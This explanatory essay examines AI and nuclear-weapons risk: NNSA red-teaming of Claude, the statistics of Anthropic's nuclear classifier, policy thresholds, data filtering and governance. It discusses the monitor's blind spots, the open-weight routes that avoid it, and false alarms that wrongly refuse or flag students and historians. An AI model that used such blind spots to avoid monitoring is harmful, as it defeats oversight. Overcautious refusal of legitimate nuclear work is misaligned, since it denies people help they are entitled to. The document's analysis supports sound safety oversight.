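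Nothing in such a study would need to be secret. The researchers could publish the participants' backgrounds, the tools each team had, the exact version of the model and whether its safeguards were on. They could also report how many teams completed each stage, how long they took and how often they caught the planted errors. For each measure, they could give the absolute and relative differences, with the uncertainty in each. They should register their measures and thresholds beforehand, and publish the results even if AI made no difference.

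It would still be unclear whether the results apply to nuclear weapons. A small panel of cleared experts could judge, stage by stage, how closely the harmless task resembles the real one. The panel would publish only a broad rating for each stage, such as "close", "partial" or "poor", with no explanation that could guide a weapon builder. Readers would have to trust those ratings, but they could check everything else. Officials should agree to the form of the ratings before the study starts, because they will find it harder to promise openness once they have seen the results.

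## What have AI companies and governments done, and does it work?

NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's models in a top secret computing environment in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, they tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model (one of the most capable available) in such an environment before.

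In a secret setting, testers can ask about sensitive points without exposing the questions or the answers. But Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, so the public doesn't know whether NNSA got anything dangerous out of the models. The company kept releasing models and the partnership continued, which suggests that officials found nothing they considered an emergency. Outsiders can't infer much more than that, and the models in the pilot were far weaker than today's.

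### From red-teaming to a classifier

After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that a conversation may be about developing weapons rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025), in Wired, reports that the list is controlled but not classified, so employees without security clearances can work with it. Anthropic's staff used it to build the classifier that the company announced in August 2025.

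Checking the classifier was difficult because NNSA couldn't share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic couldn't share its users' private conversations with NNSA. They used invented prompts instead. NNSA supplied examples, Anthropic generated hundreds more and ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

This was a sensible solution, and other companies could copy it. But officials could share the list only because it contained nothing secret, so it presumably leaves out any indicator that would itself reveal how weapons work. As a result, the classifier may be weakest on the questions that matter most to a weapon designer.

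### What the test figures show

In Anthropic's published test, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly.

The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. Axios corrected its story *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* because it had originally described the remaining 5.2 per cent as benign conversations wrongly labelled harmful, when they were harmful conversations that the classifier had missed.

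Anthropic did not publish the counts behind these percentages, but simple arithmetic recovers most of them. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful:

1 – 0.052 × *h* = 0.962

This gives *h* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052, or about 73 per cent. An Anthropic spokesperson said there were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. That implies roughly 220 harmful prompts and only about 80 benign ones, with the classifier missing about a dozen of the harmful ones. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has confirmed these estimates.

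Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of such prompts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80, so by the usual statistical standard the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 4 per cent. The detection rate is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from about 91 to 97 per cent.

Even those ranges hold only if real conversations resemble the invented ones, and Anthropic soon found that some don't. Once the classifier was running on Claude's traffic, it flagged some conversations that were only about recent events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. The false-alarm rate on real conversations is therefore above zero, but Anthropic has not disclosed it.

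### Why most flags would be false

The test set was about three-quarters harmful, while almost nobody who asks Claude about nuclear physics wants a bomb. This changes what a flag means. If *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then:

Share of flags that are genuine = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 – *p*) × *f*)

Suppose users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects and ten of them are harmful. The number ten is invented, because nobody outside the companies knows the real one. A classifier that detects 94.8 per cent of harmful conversations would flag nine or ten of them, along with a much larger number of innocent ones.

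| False-alarm rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | about 1 in 4,200 |
| 1% | 10,000 | about 1 in 1,060 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 1 in 12 |

For half the flags to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 105,000. To show a rate that low, Anthropic and NNSA would need to run more than 300,000 benign conversations through the classifier without a false alarm.

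The classifier can still be useful, because a flag can lead to a closer look instead of a refusal. Anthropic uses a second step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context allowed it to correctly identify the Middle East conversations as harmless. If a second step dismissed 99 per cent of the false flags and kept 90 per cent of the genuine ones, about ten innocent conversations would remain alongside eight or nine harmful ones in the 0.1 per cent row. A few human reviewers could easily check that many. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the second step may misclassify a conversation for the same reason the first did.

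Users who make repeated harmful requests are also easier to catch. Anthropic described the classifier as experimental and said it monitored only a percentage of traffic, without giving the figure. If it monitored one conversation in ten, a single harmful conversation would probably go unnoticed, but someone who had thirty would have about a 95 per cent chance of being flagged at least once, provided each was as recognisable as the test prompts. A weapons effort takes years, so its members would probably ask for help more than once.

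There is little published evidence that the classifier succeeds in real use. Anthropic says it has flagged concerning content, but the example given is of prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were testing deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a fair blind test, but professional testers may write more obvious prompts than a cautious weapons engineer would. Anthropic has not described the classifier flagging anyone who was actually seeking a nuclear weapon, though there may have been no such users.

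A good score also doesn't measure how consistently a company uses its tools. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that some of Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons had been off for eleven months on contractors' conversations. However accurate those filters were, they couldn't block anything while they were off. The nuclear classifier was not involved, and contractors are unlikely to be terrorists.

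### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Heidy Khlaaf called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and security theatre, according to the AI Now Institute. Her objection to NNSA's tests follows from her doubts about what a model can learn without secret data. If the testers got nothing dangerous out of Claude, that wouldn't show their questions were thorough, because Claude's training data may have contained nothing dangerous. She therefore thinks that a classifier based on such tests and common nuclear knowledge has a weak foundation.

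She is right that no one can tell how sensitive a test is without trying it on known positive cases. NNSA could create such a case by giving secret documents to a separate copy of a model on a classified computer, then checking whether NNSA's testers could get the contents back out. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has said publicly whether anyone has tried this.

Her conclusion that the classifier is pointless if Claude knows no secrets is less convincing. If weapons experts can't extract secrets from a model, ordinary users probably can't either, which is useful to know when deciding whether to release that model. The classifier also looks at what the user seems to be trying to do. A group that asks a chatbot for help with a weapon reveals its interest in one, even if every answer it gets is wrong. The company could then ban the group, as it did with the missile engineers in Yemen, and tell the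 authorities.

Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project veterans, took a milder view. He told Gault that the concerns should be taken seriously, but that he would like Anthropic to explain in more detail which risk it was worried about. A useful explanation would identify the actor, the part of the work the model might help with, and what stops that actor now. A safeguard against a curious amateur would look different from one against a state programme, and without this information nobody can judge whether a 94.8 per cent detection rate is high enough.

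Anthropic replied that much of its safety work is about building systems for future risks, and that the classifier is one such system. This is a reasonable defence of starting early, since models improve quickly and the partnership took more than a year to produce a tool. But it doesn't answer Stephenson, because a company can describe a future risk as precisely as a present one. The reply could also justify almost any safeguard, including one that is never needed.

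### Who pays for false alarms

Anthropic acknowledges that an overcautious system might refuse legitimate nuclear engineering coursework. The people most likely to be wrongly refused are students of reactor physics, engineers at enrichment companies, historians of the Manhattan Project, and analysts who check governments' claims about their arsenals, because their ordinary work sounds like a weapons effort.

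An average false-alarm rate does not show how unevenly the errors fall across users. Suppose specialists such as historians have 2 per cent of innocent conversations about nuclear subjects and attract nearly all the false alarms. An overall rate of 1 per cent would then mean that the classifier flagged about half of their conversations. A historian might find the chatbot almost unusable, while most users would never notice a problem. Companies could check for this by publishing separate false-alarm rates for conversations about engineering, history and policy.

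The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. Anthropic described its nuclear classifier as a way of monitoring conversations, so a wrong flag may only reduce the user's privacy. A refusal does more harm, although a student can still go to a library and a historian to an archive. For biology, Anthropic uses classifiers that block answers in real time and exempts approved users. Nuclear engineers could get similar exemptions, but students and independent researchers would find it hardest to qualify because they have no large employer to vouch for them.

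### Nuclear risk in company policies

The largest AI companies publish policies listing which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Many of these companies used to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a single group. The label is misleading because a CBRN policy can be almost entirely about biology.

Anthropic's policy used to set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop them (Anthropic 2026). This threshold was unusually relevant to nuclear weapons, since new state programmes are the most likely to gain from AI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now promises to keep certain protections when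 its models reach thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, changed in the same way. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 had a CBRN section whose threat models were about biology. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a CBRN heading. By July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had dropped the letters R and N and used two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers giving people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The card has no section on nuclear weapons.

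Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Neither finding is about nuclear capability. The tests behind the CB-2 finding include designing RNA sequences and predicting how proteins assemble into the shell of a virus. A model's results on those tests don't show whether it could help with a reactor or a weapon design.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, went through a similar change. Its first policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, included nuclear threats in a risk category that the company tracked. For the system card of its o1 model, OpenAI recruited nine radiological and nuclear specialists to question a version that had not been trained to refuse requests. In its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, it moved nuclear and radiological threats to a lower level called a Research Category. OpenAI tests for tracked risks whenever it releases a major model, but it commits only to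 further study of risks in research categories.

OpenAI tracks a risk if it meets five conditions:

- there is a plausible way for AI to cause the harm
- OpenAI can measure the relevant ability
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- nobody could do the same thing with the tools of about 2021
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo

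A nuclear explosion in a city would obviously be severe and irreversible. OpenAI did not explain which of its conditions nuclear risk fails, but it is most likely measurement. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI writes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". It also mentions physical barriers, including the need for fissile material and specialised equipment.

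That document names nuclear attacks among the risks it covers. But the lowest of its three CBRN tiers describes help that adds little to what a search engine provides, and the two higher tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. No tier would cover a model that became very good at nuclear weapons work. OpenAI says it will keep developing threat models for nuclear risk and consulting national security officials.

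| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | Thresholds for CBRN weapons together | CBRN as a tracked category |
| Policy in 2026 | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear risk named, but no nuclear tier |
| Work specific to nuclear risk | NNSA red-teaming and a classifier | Questioning of o1 by nine specialists; further study promised |
| Published results | Classifier test figures, but no red-teaming findings | No nuclear threshold to report against |

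Both companies may still be worried about nuclear weapons despite the missing thresholds. When Anthropic announced the classifier, it said its evaluations with NNSA were continuing, and this kind of work doesn't depend on a threshold. But outsiders have to trust private arrangements on nuclear risk, because there is no public threshold that would let them see when a company should act and complain if it doesn't.

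OpenAI's reasoning also means that a risk can go without close tracking because it is hard to measure, even if it isn't small. Secrecy makes nuclear risk harder for a company to measure than biological risk, whichever is more dangerous. Anthropic got past some of this secrecy by working with NNSA, but it has not used that work to set a public nuclear threshold either.

Outside risk assessments show the same pattern. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) says that developers and government AI institutes now consider a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI's help a credible concern. That list leaves out nuclear attacks, even though the paper comes from the Belfer Center, which has published some of the best-known warnings about nuclear terrorism. The paper also makes nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled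 attack might happen. Casper and colleagues, like the companies, probably consider a nuclear attack much harder to carry out because fissile material is so scarce. That is a good reason to put biology first for terrorism, but a weaker reason to leave out states that can make their own fissile material.

### Filtering the training data

A developer could remove dangerous material from the text a model learns from, instead of monitoring what users ask. Developers already filter training data for various purposes. Anthropic, for example, says it removed duplicates and used classifiers to sort the training text for Opus 5.

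The main attraction is that the protection would be part of the model. Users can't easily get a model to reveal something it never learned, and the developer doesn't need to read anyone's conversations. The protection would also be in any copy of the model, whereas a classifier stays on the company's computers.

For nuclear weapons, though, deciding what to remove is hard. Physics textbooks cover fission, and a model trained without that material would be of little use to reactor engineers and doctors. Removing only detailed writing about weapons would be more practical, but the Livermore physicists apparently made considerable progress using general literature, and a model that reasons well might do the same. An assistant that can search the web could also find whatever its developer had removed. So filtering would probably be better at stopping a model from repeating a rare document than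 at stopping it from helping a capable engineer.

Someone would also have to choose which documents to remove. Officials know best which public ones are accurate, but a government list of pages to delete would help a weapons programme find them. NNSA could perhaps run a secret filter on a developer's training data itself, but the company would have to hand over the data, and comparing it before and after might still reveal what had been removed.

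If Khlaaf is right that the most valuable facts are secret and were never in the training data, both the benefit of filtering and the risk of not filtering are smaller, because neither choice affects those facts. Filtering could only remove public material, which is scattered and only partly reliable. That might slow a beginner, but it is doubtful that it would slow anyone who could get fissile material.

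### Models that anyone can run

Classifiers and account bans work only on a company's own service, so they offer no protection once someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware.

This matters most for state programmes. A government secretly developing nuclear weapons has good reason to keep its questions away from a foreign company, and it can afford the computers to run a model itself. A company's classifier is therefore least likely to check questions from the actor most likely to benefit from an assistant. But the group in Yemen used Claude for its missiles, so some weapons engineers evidently put convenience ahead of secrecy, at least for conventional weapons.

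One advantage of open-weight models for governments is that NNSA can download them and test them on a classified computer without asking the developer. If a test showed that a released model was dangerous, it would be too late to restrict the model, but officials could still tighten security around fissile material and watch for purchases the model might encourage. Testing before release would be much more useful, but it would need the developer's cooperation.

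If a freely available model gives equally good help, a refusal by Claude or ChatGPT mainly leads the user to switch to that model. The refusal matters when the closed model is clearly better, so companies have the strongest reason to guard their newest models. Each safeguard becomes less useful as open models catch up.

### Proposals for governance

Several proposals aim to make the cooperation between Anthropic and NNSA less dependent on one company's goodwill. The most developed comes from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which brought more than 100 experts to the Asilomar conference centre in California in April 2026. Five of the organisers described the results in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that June (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*).

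They argue that AI companies usually discover a dangerous ability long before governments can respond, but often stop short of restricting models that make money. They want a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. One of their seven published principles is to make nuclear and biological research more resistant to proliferation as AI improves. Another is that AI could help inspectors detect secret weapons work, but must not weaken existing standards for evidence that people can explain and check.

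A standing forum would help smaller developers, who may currently have nobody to ask. But the principles are very general. Herzog and colleagues call them a first statement that should change with experience, and a company could endorse the ones on proliferation without changing its next model. Secrecy would also limit the forum, since most members would not be allowed to see the evidence that a nuclear ability was dangerous. NNSA's unclassified list of indicators suggests one way round this, in which cleared officials run the tests and give developers only the information they need to act.

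The Federation of American Scientists held a meeting of more than 60 people in February 2026. Most of the discussion was about AI in the command of nuclear forces, but participants identified a problem that also applies to proliferation. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, while developers know little about how nuclear institutions work. The federation suggests regular channels for sharing information among government, developers, national laboratories and outside experts, and a system for reporting incidents.

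There are reasons to doubt that an AI equivalent of the nuclear nonproliferation regime could be created. Governments developed nuclear weapons and kept control of them, whereas private companies lead AI research. IAEA inspectors can also weigh plutonium and count centrifuges, but a model's weights are a file that anyone can copy without anything going missing.

International agreement looks distant. Herzog and colleagues report that the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control in December 2025. But at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, specific language on AI and nuclear risk no longer appeared in the final draft. The remaining work is mostly national and voluntary. The available measure that would probably add the most for the least money is regular classified testing of both closed and open-weight models, with a short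 public statement of which abilities NNSA had tested and whether it found a serious concern.
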